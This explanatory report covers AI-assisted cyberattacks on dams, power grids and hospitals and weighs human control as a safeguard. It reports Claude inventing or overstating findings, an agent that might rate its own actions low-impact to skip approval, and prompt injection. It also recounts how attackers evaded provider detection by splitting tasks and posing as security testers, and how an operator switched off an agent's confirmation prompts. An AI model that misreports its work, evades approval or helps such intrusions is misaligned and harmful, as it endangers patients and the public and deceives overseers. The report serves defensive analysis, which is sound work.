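# AI-enabled cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and human control as a safeguard

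## How hospitals, dams and power grids are controlled, and where people can intervene

Critical infrastructure means services whose failure endangers life or the economy, such as hospitals, water supply, dams and electricity. These services run on computers that criminals and governments have long broken into. Some attackers now give part of the work to an AI model or an AI agent, which is a model that uses software tools to plan and carry out a series of actions, checking the results as it goes. One proposed safeguard is human control, which means that a person must approve what an AI system does, supervise it, or at least be able to stop it. How much this helps depends on which AI system the person controls and what the computers under attack do.

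### IT, OT and the path of one command

An infrastructure operator usually runs two kinds of computer systems. Information technology (IT) covers office systems such as email, records, billing and ordinary servers. Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that monitor and move physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, Stouffer, Pease and colleagues (2023) report that OT is used in all sixteen sectors that the US government counts as critical.

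Information technology (IT) and operational technology (OT) once had little in common. OT was isolated and ran on specialised hardware with its own communication protocols. Operators then adopted cheap standard networking, partly to connect plants with head office and partly to let engineers log in remotely. Because of those connections, an intruder who starts in an email account can end up close to the systems that control a pump.

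Suppose an operator at a water utility wants to raise the water level in a storage tank from three metres to four. The operator enters the new target level, which engineers call the set point, on a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) screen. SCADA is the software through which operators watch and command many controllers from one place. A server in the control centre sends the set point by radio, fibre or telephone line to a programmable logic controller (PLC) beside the tank, a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches equipment according to a stored program. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on such controllers, describes the short cycle that a PLC repeats continuously: read the inputs, compute, send the outputs. On its next cycle, the PLC compares the sensor's reading of three metres with the new set point and sends the inlet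 valve a command to open. When the reading reaches four metres, the PLC closes the valve. Meanwhile, the server collects readings from the PLC at fixed intervals, perhaps every five seconds or every minute, and the level shown on the operator's screen rises.

The operator in this example only chose a number, and the loop of sensor, controller and valve made the adjustments automatically. Such loops run in cycles of milliseconds to minutes, and Stouffer and colleagues note that people may be unable to meet the loops' timing requirements reliably. Requiring a person to approve every valve movement would therefore be unworkable in most plants, with or without AI.

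The operator also knows the water level only through the sensor, the PLC, the network and the screen, so human supervision depends on accurate readings. An intruder who alters the readings along that path can hide a dangerous water level, or trick the operator into causing damage by making a safe level look dangerous.

### Safety systems, manual operation and old equipment

Some plants also have a safety system, separate equipment that brings a process to a safe state when it passes set limits, whatever the main controls are doing. It has its own sensors, logic, and valves or switches. Engineers traditionally kept it physically apart from the main controls so that a fault in one could not spread to the other, but some newer products connect the two to share data. Assante and Lee (2015), in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, warn that a shared network greatly reduces the work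 an attacker has to do. According to Stouffer and colleagues, the most formal safety systems are found mainly in chemical plants, refineries and nuclear facilities.

The other fallback is human operators. A well-designed plant can step down from full automation to an emergency mode in which operators do more, and then to manual operation with no automation. This requires staff who still know how to run the equipment by hand and can get to it, and some pumping stations and substations are remote. Some PLCs and safety systems also have a physical key switch, which Stouffer and colleagues advise leaving in the "Run" position except while engineers are programming the device.

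Office IT departments install security fixes quickly and restart machines when in doubt, but neither practice suits operational technology (OT). OT often stays in service for ten to fifteen years or longer, compared with three to five for office equipment, and much of it runs operating systems that no longer receive fixes. When a fix is available, the vendor and the plant must both test it first, and the plant must schedule the outage days or weeks ahead. Older devices may have no password protection or encryption, and too little spare computing capacity to add them. Some vendors withdraw support if the owner installs another company's security software without approval.

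Shutting the system down is not an easy solution, because an outage may be what the attacker wanted. Stouffer and colleagues write that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable."

### What an attack does to a hospital, and what it does to a dam

A hospital is mainly an IT target because its staff depend on patient records, test results, scans and the network that carries them. When ransomware (malicious software that locks data or systems until the victim pays) takes these away, care slows down, and patients are harmed by delay and missing information rather than by broken machinery. Hospitals also contain operational technology (OT), such as the building controls that run ventilation and electrical systems, but losing the records and the network is enough to hurt people.

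At a dam or on a power grid, losing the billing database is a nuisance, but a gate opening or a breaker tripping at the wrong moment is dangerous. Failures in a grid can also spread. Stouffer and colleagues describe a scenario in which a broken communications link leaves the grid's operators unable to see or control part of the system. A large generating unit goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance sets off failures over a wide area. Water treatment and fuel pipelines that rely on the grid then fail as well.

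This difference affects what staff on site can do. A dam operator who distrusts what the screen shows can send someone to look at the gate, but a nurse who has lost the record of a patient's allergies can only check paper records or ask the patient.

### The stages of an attack, and where AI could help

Assante and Lee divide an attack on industrial equipment into two stages. In the first, which resembles ordinary espionage, the attacker gets into the network and collects information. In the second, the attacker develops an attack for that particular plant and tests it on similar equipment before using it. AI's contribution is easier to see if these stages are divided into five steps: finding a target, getting in, crossing from IT to OT, understanding the process, and causing an effect. If an owner has connected OT directly to the internet, attackers can skip the early steps.

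AI gives attackers little help by speeding up a step that was already easy. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) therefore uses breach records from the security firm Mandiant, and experts' estimates of the resources each phase of an attack requires, to find the bottlenecks where AI would make a real difference.

Finding a target is largely a matter of reading and sorting, which a model can do for many organisations at once. Getting in requires finding weak points, then writing and adjusting tools until one works. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) documents AI doing both. A group that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to attack roughly thirty organisations, including chemical manufacturers, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that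 the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The group aimed to steal information, so the campaign provides no evidence about the steps that lead to physical damage.

To cross from IT to OT, an attacker must recognise which of hundreds of servers leads to the plant. An AI model trained on a great deal of technical documentation can supply that knowledge to an attacker who lacks it. This happened in a 2026 intrusion at a Mexican water utility, which the industrial security firm Dragos analysed in *AI in the Breach*. The attempt to reach the plant failed.

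Assante and Lee argued in 2015 that industrial attacks differ from other cyberattacks in requiring an understanding of the physical process. An attacker who wants a predictable physical effect has to learn how the plant works, why its engineers built it that way and how its safety design will respond. Assante and Lee expected this to take prolonged development and testing. A model could shorten the work by reading manuals and engineering files and by inferring which stored value in a controller moves which piece of equipment. An agent could make that inference by changing a value, watching how the process responds and trying again. Crude disruption of a plant is much easier than controlled, repeatable damage.

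Zhou and colleagues have measured these last two steps. They set agents running on five families of AI models against four commercial PLCs, each connected to simulated physical processes. In 75 of 240 runs, or 31 percent, the agent produced and sustained the harmful physical condition the task called for. In 98 of the failed runs, the agent never obtained a valid reading from the controller, and in another 62 it changed a value that mattered but could not hold the process in the intended state. The runs averaged about half an hour of controller time, for a total of 118 hours. The agents started with a network path to the controller and a description of the process, both of which a real attacker would have to obtain. Even so, a success rate near a third in such short runs suggests that knowledge of the process is a weaker barrier than it was in 2015.

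### What "human control" can mean

With a human in the loop, an AI system's action waits for a person's approval. With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. If that person is asleep, busy or confused, the action doesn't happen in the first arrangement but goes ahead in the second. A shutdown switch, also called a kill switch, stops an AI system or disconnects it from what it controls, but doesn't determine how equipment such as pumps will run afterwards.

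Other writers use "human in the loop" more loosely. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, in *Humans in the loop*, apply it to any design that integrates human oversight, intervention and collaboration into automated decision-making. Stouffer and colleagues use it even for a door alarm that a guard goes to investigate. The narrow meaning is more useful for judging incidents because it provides a definite test, which is whether there was a moment when one person's refusal would have stopped the action. Refusal also has to be a real possibility. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough (automation bias), and EDPS (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor, stresses that how an organisation implements oversight can decide how well it works.

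### Four places where a person could hold control

**The company that provides the model** can act against customers who misuse it. If the model is hosted, meaning that it runs on the provider's computers, staff can monitor use and cut it off. In the espionage case, Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025, spent ten days mapping it, banned the accounts as it identified them and notified the affected organisations. By then some of the intrusions had succeeded. The attackers had posed as employees of security firms and split the work into tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. The maker of an open-weight model has none of these powers and cannot withdraw the model, because anyone can download its files and run it.

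An AI agent may do something its own operator never wanted, either through error or because somebody planted instructions in the data it reads, which is known as prompt injection. In the worst case, called "loss of control", the operator cannot promptly stop it. On May 1, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), and five partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain released guidance on adopting such agents. CyberScoop reported that the agencies want a human to approve high-impact actions, and want the system's designers to decide which actions those are. An agent that made that decision itself could avoid the check by classifying its own actions as low-impact.

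This kind of control assumes that the operator means well, but an attacker who runs an agent is also its operator. The people behind the espionage campaign formally kept a human in the loop by approving the important steps: the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, the AI worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work.

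Human review did not protect the victims, because the reviewer wanted the break-in to succeed. If anything, it helped the attack, since Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, and the operators had to check its results before relying on them. An attacker might still supervise its agent closely if it has its own reasons for caution. Assante and Lee point out that even snooping in an industrial network can accidentally disrupt equipment, and that the victim may mistake the accident for a deliberate attack, which is a serious risk if the attacker is a government. But the victim can neither see that supervision nor rely on it. A law requiring human approval adds no protection, since an attacker can approve its agent's actions and continue the attack.

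When a plant uses AI to run equipment, the AI itself can be a danger. It may give bad advice or move equipment wrongly because its data are poor, the process has changed since its training, or it hallucinates. In December 2025, the US agency CISA, Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and seven partners wrote *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which deals with this danger. The agencies note that plants typically use predictive models close to the equipment and language models in the business network, and they advise against letting language models make safety decisions. They also advise limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, since trouble can escalate before operators notice it. They want every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, but warn that staff who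 rely on the AI may lose the manual skills this fallback requires. An outside attacker who sends commands directly to a PLC bypasses all of these checks.

**Defenders use AI to respond to attacks** because an intrusion can move faster than their staff. Human control of the response is meant to prevent hasty or mistaken actions, above all ones that cut off a service people need. The hardest such decision is when to disconnect the plant from other networks. ASD's ACSC (2026) recommends disconnecting in stages and gives the example of a fictitious electricity company. The company first blocks remote workers from operational technology (OT), then blocks remote access from its own premises, then severs the links between office and plant, then drops the less important links to other OT networks, and finally isolates the vital systems completely. During isolation, staff must handle normally automatic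 exchanges with neighbouring utilities by hand, security updates stop arriving, and outsiders can see less of what is going wrong. According to SecurityWeek, operators should nonetheless prepare to deliver essential services in that state for weeks or even months.

The Australian centre also wants operators to define the trigger for each step in advance. This lets people make many of the judgements before an attack, when they have time to debate them. A utility could then let software block remote logins as soon as a trigger is met, but still require a person to order full isolation.

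## Dams and power grids: what it takes to cause physical disruption

Intruders were operating valves and breakers remotely years before AI models could help them. The effects of intrusions at two dams, on the Ukrainian grid and at Polish energy sites are the baseline for judging what AI adds.

### Two small dams

The Bowman Avenue Dam controls floods in a suburb north of New York City. It is only about 20 feet (six metres) tall, according to PBS News' *Banks, dam targeted by Iranian hackers, U.S. says; 7 charged*. In March 2016, US prosecutors charged Hamid Firoozi, who worked for an Iranian computer company, with breaking into the dam's SCADA system. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Seven Iranians*, he got in repeatedly between August 28 and September 18, 2013. He could read the water level, the temperature and the status of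 the sluice gate, which controls how much water passes. That access would normally have let him move the gate too but, unknown to him, someone had manually disconnected the gate for maintenance.

The break-in was unsophisticated. Infosecurity Magazine's *Iran Behind NY Dam Attack, Financial DDoS Onslaught* mentions off-the-shelf tools. Prosecutors said Iran's Revolutionary Guard sponsored Firoozi's employer, and they charged him and six other Iranians over a campaign that knocked bank websites offline. They did not say when anyone noticed the intrusion at the dam, so the three weeks are how long he had access, not how long it took to discover him.

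These are all allegations, and one part conflicts with an earlier account. Shortly before the charges became public, Fortune (2016) carried a Reuters report that US officials believed the hackers had reached only some back-office systems, which would mean they could not have moved the gate. By the prosecutors' account, only maintenance work unrelated to security prevented a hacker from moving it.

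On April 7, 2025, at Lake Risevatnet in Bremanger, western Norway, intruders got into a dam's control panel that was accessible from the web and had a weak password, according to heise online's *Cyberattack*. The panel controlled the valves that maintain the dam's minimum flow, the amount of water it must always let through. The intruders opened the valves fully, and nobody noticed for four hours. The dam's owner discovered the problem that day and reported it to the Norwegian authorities on April 10, according to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Breach Norwegian Dam, Open Water Valves for 4 Hours* (2025).

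The open valves released 497 litres a second more than the required minimum. Four hours is 14,400 seconds, so the extra water comes to:

497 litres per second × 14,400 seconds = 7,156,800 litres

The four-hour release came to about 7,160 cubic metres of water, or nearly three Olympic swimming pools. Nobody was hurt, and the water did no damage. Tarnopolsky (2025), in *One Weak Password, Full Process Control*, puts the riverbed's capacity at 20,000 litres a second, so the extra flow was about 2.5 percent of what the river could carry. The Asia Business Daily's *Russian Hackers Secretly Open Dam Valves for Four Hours* gives that figure as the limit on the dam's discharge, and adds that the water level was low at the time.

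Judging by the numbers, safety probably depended more on the size of the valves than on the "sheer luck and detection" credited by Tarnopolsky, who works for the industrial security company Radiflow. The intruders had already set the valves to 100 percent, so a fifth or sixth hour would have wasted more water without making the river any more dangerous. If the same weak password protected a large spillway gate above a town, intruders could cause a dangerous flood.

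The Record reported that in August 2025 the head of Norway's police security service, PST, said the service suspected pro-Russian hackers of the attack and that such operations aim to spread fear and unrest. The target fits that explanation. The dam serves a fishery and is not part of the power grid, so the attack had little practical value, but a video of it appeared on Telegram the same day, according to Water Power Magazine. The Russian embassy in Oslo called the accusation "unfounded and politically motivated", as quoted in The Star's *Norway's security service sees stepped-up Russian espionage in Arctic* (2026).

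No investigator has shown that AI played a role at either dam, and it is hard to see what it would have contributed, since guessing a weak password and dragging a setting to its maximum require no expertise.

### Ukraine, 2015 and 2016

Causing a blackout took much more work. On December 23, 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional distribution companies in Ukraine, in the first publicly confirmed blackout caused by a cyberattack. Robert M. Lee, Michael Assante and Tim Conway concluded in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) that the intruders had been inside the companies' networks for six months or more. The intruders got into the office networks through infected email attachments, then stole passwords, found the remote connections into the control systems and learned how each company ran its part of the grid.

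On the day, the attackers used the operators' own control software to open breakers, and at one company thirty substations lost power for about three hours. They had also planned to hinder the recovery, so they wiped control-room computers, disabled the devices that carried commands to the substations, and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report outages. Without remote control, crews had to drive to the substations and close the breakers by hand. All customers had power again within about six hours, but the companies had to run their networks with reduced automation for months.

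The second attack, shortly before midnight on December 17, 2016, hit a single transmission substation north of Kyiv and cut off roughly a fifth of the capital's electricity consumption at that hour. This time the intruders sent commands to the breakers with malicious software they had written, known as Industroyer or CrashOverride, instead of clicking through an operator's screens. The software used the grid equipment's own protocols. The Ukrainian security company ISSP estimated that the intruders had spent about six months in the grid company's network. Staff switched to manual operation and restored full supply in about an hour and a quarter.

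That looks like a small effect for a more capable tool. In 2019, Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the industrial security firm Dragos, suggested that the attackers meant the blackout to be only the first step. In his reconstruction, they expected staff to hurry to reconnect the substation by hand, without working screens, as their colleagues had done a year earlier. By then, the attackers meant to have disabled the relays that automatically cut off faulty equipment, so that reconnecting could cause physical damage and a much longer outage. An error in the malicious software prevented it from disabling the relays.

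Slowik inferred the plan from the software, and nobody has confirmed it. If he is right, the attackers in 2016 hoped to exploit the kind of manual recovery that had restored power in Ukraine in 2015. His account also shows how hard it is to produce a specific physical effect. The group, which researchers call Sandworm, had months of access, government backing and a successful attack to learn from, and it still got the most important part wrong. In 2020 US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers in connection with both attacks, which took place years before today's language models existed.

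### Poland, December 2025

Nine years later, on December 29, 2025, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a large combined heat and power plant and a manufacturing company during cold, snowy weather. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

The intruders entered the wind and solar farms' systems through internet-facing remote-access devices that did not require multi-factor authentication. They then used default passwords to reach equipment in the normally unstaffed substations that connect the farms to the grid. At some sites they had changed computer settings as early as December 8, and on December 25 they scanned networks and tried out logins. On the day of the attack, they ruined controllers and communication devices, at least partly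 with automated tools. Some operator-screen computers escaped damage because their passwords differed from the one the attackers knew, and the attackers failed to guess them.

The grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the turbines and panels kept generating power. CERT Polska judges that the intruders had enough access to disrupt generation as well. It is unknown why they did not. They may not have known how, or may have wanted only to wreck equipment. According to the same analysis, the national grid would have remained stable even if they had taken all 30 farms offline.

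The large heat and power plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Suspicious activity there went back to March 2025 and included a search for industrial control systems, though CERT Polska could not confirm that the same group was behind both the early and late activity. On December 29 the attackers launched a wiper, a program that destroys data, across the plant's internal network. Security software detected the file changes and stopped the wiper on more than 100 machines where it had already started. The software did not need a person's approval, which mattered because the wiper was already overwriting files. The attackers tried a modified version later that day, which also failed.

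Politicians have described the danger in stronger terms than the investigators have. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* claims that the attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity, and a senior Polish minister said it had come "very close" to causing a blackout on that scale. CERT Polska's figure of nearly half a million refers to people who get heat from the large plant, and its report contains no estimate of what would have happened to them if the wiper had succeeded. Losing heat on a cold night would have been serious, but the published evidence does not show that a blackout was close.

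In the same July 2026 announcement, Britain and EU member states blamed Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. CERT Polska had earlier traced the attackers' infrastructure to a group that several security companies associate with spying on the energy sector. CERT Polska found no public reports of earlier destructive attacks by that group, and could not determine whether Sandworm took part.

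Investigators have shown no AI role in the attacks on the Polish wind farms, solar farms or heat plants, but CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote most of a different wiper used against the manufacturing company. One function differed in style from the rest of the script and contained nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write. It was apparently meant to save time by overwriting only part of each file, but it ran much more slowly than overwriting the whole file would have. The AI-written code did help the attackers in one way, because it had no distinctive features that investigators could use to identify them.

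### The plant that blamed a contractor

One of the Polish attacks did stop machinery, but this became public only in August 2026, in CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. At about seven in the morning on December 29, a steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down at a smaller heat and power plant that serves about 50,000 residents. Maintenance was under way, so staff assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake and reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks, and it needed more than three months to reconstruct what had happened.

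The intruders had started at a wind farm. From there they entered a private mobile data network that a grid operator used to communicate with its sites. On that network they found a controller at the heat plant that still had its factory password. The plant and the wind farm had no other connection. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* notes that the industry treats such networks as closed to outsiders. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack by this route and found that the underlying configuration mistake is common in Poland.

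Once inside, the intruders explored the plant's network for about a week. On December 25 they connected to three of its PLCs, probably to prepare for the attack. Four days later they switched PLCs into stop mode and set passwords that locked the staff out. They also disabled communication equipment to slow repairs. Some of their attempts on other devices failed, most likely because their reconnaissance was incomplete.

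Plant staff began the recovery at about 7:30, although the intruders remained in the network until after ten. The staff reset the locked controllers to factory settings and reloaded the control programs from backups. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or power. The resets also erased the controllers' logs, which is one reason the investigation took so long, but they were a sensible choice because people were depending on the heat in midwinter.

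Good backups and staff who could use them were enough to restore the plant, even though the staff didn't know they were under attack. The attack was at first mistaken for a contractor's error, and it might never have been identified if CERT Polska had not been investigating 30 other break-ins from the same day. Other attacks may also have been mistaken for errors, which is a reason for caution about the whole record of industrial attacks.

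### A British generator, summer 2026

Much less is publicly known about a British plant that went offline for four days in July 2026. The Sunday Telegraph first reported the attack in August and attributed it to hackers linked to Iran. The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026) quotes the government calling the site a "small-scale energy generator" and saying the wider energy system was never at risk. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) says the incident was reported to the National Cyber Security Centre. Reuters' *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran-linked cyber attack reports* says officials then briefed the heads of energy companies on protecting their sites.

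Markus Mueller of the industrial security firm Nozomi Networks points out in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) that the kind of plant and the devices the hackers reached are not public. It is also unclear whether the hackers stopped the generator themselves or the operator shut it down as a precaution. If the operator shut it down, the hackers did not produce the physical effect directly but created enough doubt for a person to stop the plant, and the four days may reflect the time it took to check the equipment.

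Nobody has shown that AI played a part. The suggestion that it did is based on the attacks on US water systems that summer, in which hackers used an AI-generated script against a common industrial device. Mueller has "medium confidence" that the same group was behind the British and American attacks. Even if he is right, the group may have used AI only in the American attacks.

### From reaching a control to choosing an effect

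In several of these cases the intruders reached a control that moves equipment, but what they could do with it varied greatly. It depended mostly on how well they understood the physical process that the equipment is part of.

An attacker can cause some effects with almost no understanding of the equipment. A person who finds a valve setting can raise it to the maximum, and a person who can log in to a PLC can stop it. The intruders at the smaller Polish plant did not need to know how a steam turbine works, because stopping its controller was enough to shut it down. But someone who attacks this way also has little control over the result, which depends on how much the valve can pass or what the plant does when its controller stops. Engineers have usually chosen both with failures in mind.

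To cause the 2015 blackout in Ukraine, the attackers had to know which breakers fed which areas, work across three companies on the same afternoon, and anticipate how staff would try to recover. Achieving this deliberate effect took them at least half a year. If Slowik is right about 2016, causing lasting damage to equipment would have required the attackers to predict how the substation would behave electrically while people were reconnecting it, which they failed to do.

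AI would have to supply this understanding to change the baseline much, and it comes in two kinds. One is knowledge of devices, such as how a given make of controller accepts commands. This knowledge is the same at every plant and is written in manuals. Mueller told Sabin that attackers once had to get hold of the devices or study the manuals themselves, and other experts in the same article say AI reduces the time and expertise this takes.

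The other kind is knowledge of one particular plant, such as which pump a stored value controls, how much water the channel below a gate can carry, or which backup starts when a turbine stops. Some of this knowledge is in files on the victim's network. In the victims' cloud accounts, the attackers in Poland took a particular interest in emails and documents about SCADA systems and the modernisation of industrial networks. A model could sort through thousands of such files far faster than a person, so work that would take a person months might take days.

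Other facts about a plant may not be recorded in any file that an intruder can steal. If the indictment is accurate, Firoozi had access to the Bowman Avenue Dam's controls for three weeks and could read the status of its gate, but did not know that someone had disconnected it. An AI model reading the same screens might also have missed the disconnection.

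## Hospitals: ransomware, harm to patients and extortion run with AI

A criminal who attacks a hospital can do serious harm without learning how that hospital works, because locking ordinary office computers is enough to delay treatment. An intruder at a dam or substation has to learn how the site works to cause a particular effect there.

### How a computer outage reaches the patient

When ransomware locks a hospital's systems, staff go back to pen and paper. Without the electronic record, they can't look up a patient's medication or earlier test results, and harmful drug reactions may become more common. New laboratory results arrive late, and doctors may be unable to open X-rays and CT scans. Emergency departments often send ambulances elsewhere, so a heart attack patient may lose time on the way to a more distant hospital. According to *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals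 that experienced a ransomware attack*, nearly three-quarters of ransomware attacks on US hospitals affected care.

Attacks can also overwhelm hospital staff. During a 2022 attack on the hospital chain CommonSpirit Health, emergency nurses in Silverdale, Washington, reportedly called 911 because they were "drowning" in patients (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, *Hacked to Pieces?*, working paper).

*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists 132 kinds of harm collected from 59 published studies and another 184 from Reddit posts. A delay of minutes or hours can be decisive for patients with a stroke, cardiac arrest or major injury. People with cancer or diabetes are also at risk because their treatment depends heavily on digital systems, and they can deteriorate quickly without it. Some medical equipment also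 fails, and the review links fetal deaths to the loss of remote monitoring. Reddit users described electronic door locks that kept staff from giving life-saving treatment.

The total of 316 includes disruptions that the reviewing clinicians judged to be a risk, whether or not anyone was hurt. More than half of the entries are based on Reddit posts, so the total does not indicate how often patients come to harm.

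### How many patients die

*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), the final version of which appeared in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*, provides the best evidence on deaths. The researchers built a database of 374 ransomware attacks on US health care providers between 2016 and 2021 and linked it to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. According to the working paper, 74 of the attacks hit a total of 163 hospitals.

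They could not simply compare patients who were in hospital when an attack began with patients who had recently left, because people still in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker. So they measured that gap at the attacked hospitals and subtracted the same gap at similar hospitals in the same state that nobody had attacked. In the published appendix, Neprash and colleagues report that at the unattacked hospitals, patients still there on the day of the attack were 2.77 percentage points more likely to die in hospital than patients whose stay had already ended. At the attacked hospitals the gap was 3.95 points. The difference is the estimated effect of the attack:

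3.95 − 2.77 = 1.18 percentage points

Adjusting for age, chronic illness, intensive care and other characteristics raises the estimate slightly, to 1.27 percentage points. The average death rate in the sample was 3.74 percent, so this is a relative increase of 34 percent. When the researchers used hospitals attacked later as the comparison, they found an increase of 1.40 points, or 38 percent. Either way, an attack led to about 13 or 14 additional deaths for every 1,000 Medicare patients who were in hospital when it began.

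These estimates are imprecise. The standard error on the 1.27 points is 0.44, so the data are compatible with an increase of about 0.4 to 2.1 points, or from a tenth more deaths to over half more. The estimates also depend on which unattacked hospitals are used for comparison. In the working paper, McGlave and colleagues used a different set and found an increase of only 0.77 points, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

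The working paper also found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Perhaps some of the patients who died would have died within weeks anyway, or the 30-day figure varies too much to show an effect of this size. The death rate rose more in the worst attacks, as one would expect if the outages caused the deaths. It rose by 36 to 55 percent in the 31 attacks for which news reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care. Across all the attacks, it rose by 62 to 73 percent among Black patients.

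Patient numbers at hospitals hit by ransomware fell by 17 to 24 percent in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Neighbouring hospitals took in most of the displaced patients, and the researchers found no rise in deaths at those hospitals. SecureWorld (2024), citing earlier research, reports that ransomware attacks killed an estimated 42 to 67 Medicare patients over six years. The full number is probably higher, since the estimate leaves out patients who weren't on Medicare.

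All these attacks happened before criminals had capable AI agents. The study measures the harm from an outage, whoever or whatever caused it. AI would add to the deaths mainly by making outages more frequent, longer or more severe.

### Synnovis and a death in London

Statistical studies can't identify which patients died because of an attack, and hospitals rarely do. But the National Health Service (NHS) said the June 3, 2024 attack on Synnovis, a company that runs laboratories for it in London, contributed to a patient's death. The criminal group Qilin locked the company's systems with ransomware, according to The Record's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death, says Britain's NHS*.

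Three large hospital trusts, two mental health trusts and family doctors across six boroughs all lost normal blood testing at the same time when criminals attacked Synnovis, which served them all. The criminals did not have to break into any hospital. Hospitals could no longer match blood to patients, so they gave everyone type O, which contributed to a national shortage, Manx Radio reported. The attack disrupted more than 10,000 appointments, and hospitals cancelled over a thousand operations, according to a Health Service Journal report carried by Patient Safety Learning.

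A year later, King's College, one of the affected hospital trusts, disclosed that a patient's unexpected death was linked to the attack. Its investigation found that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors, according to the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death*. Claims Journal (2025) describes this as the first known case of health officials publicly confirming that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death. Straw and colleagues cite a count of 170 incidents of patient harm.

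Nobody has shown that AI played a part. The clinicians at King's still had full control over their decisions, but they were waiting for information that the laboratory could not supply in time.

### One criminal and seventeen victims

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for it. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations within about a month, including health care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data, which included patients' records, but didn't lock any systems. Publishing such data can do lasting harm to the people concerned, but it doesn't stop a laboratory or divert an ambulance, so the mortality figures do not apply.

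Claude Code did most of the technical work. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak points, collected passwords, moved through the victims' networks and disguised malicious programs to get past security software. It also made decisions a criminal gang would normally make itself. It chose which data to copy, studied stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay, and wrote a tailored ransom note for each one. Demands usually ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin but were occasionally higher.

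The operator decided to run an extortion campaign and wrote a standing instruction file with preferred methods and rules for choosing among targets. The file included a cover story in which the operator was an authorised security tester. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, telling The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". This seems slightly too strong, because in a simulated session summary that Anthropic published to illustrate the case, the operator supplies the access details for the network and tells the agent when to move on to the next victim.

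According to the same summary, the operator had switched off the agent's requests for confirmation. The product asked for human approval by default, but the human it asked was the attacker. The Chinese espionage group that used Claude Code later that year still approved the main steps.

Only someone at Anthropic could stop the campaign against the operator's will. The company banned the accounts, passed technical indicators to partners, and began building an automated detector for this kind of activity and a second detection method. It has not explained how it first noticed the operation. By the time it acted, the agent had already been used against perhaps 17 or more victims. Anthropic does not name them, so outsiders cannot check how much the AI contributed to each intrusion.

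The same report describes a seller who used Claude to develop ransomware, work that Anthropic says would once have required years of training. This case is closer to the kind of attack that shuts a hospital, though the seller used the AI to write the ransomware, not to carry out attacks with it.

### Faster extortion in 2026

The extortion cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) again involve stealing data and threatening to publish it. Anthropic suspects the attackers were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for large data thefts. Their victims included an airline and a technology provider. In one case, the attackers went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another, after a break-in at a software company, they took data belonging to about 200 of its customers and then collected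 login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of that work. In most of the report's cyber operations, people still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

The attack on the software company is particularly worrying for hospitals. Like Synnovis, the company was a supplier whose customers could do little to protect themselves once criminals were inside its systems. Such suppliers become more attractive targets when an AI agent can sort through 200 customers' data in the time a person would need for a few.

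The attackers also made Anthropic's control less effective by stealing AI access keys from victims and using one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. To a provider, this traffic appears to come from a legitimate customer's account, and disabling the key also cuts off that customer. In later intrusions at a Mexican water utility and several energy companies, AI agents worked inside infrastructure networks.

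### The New Mexico outage

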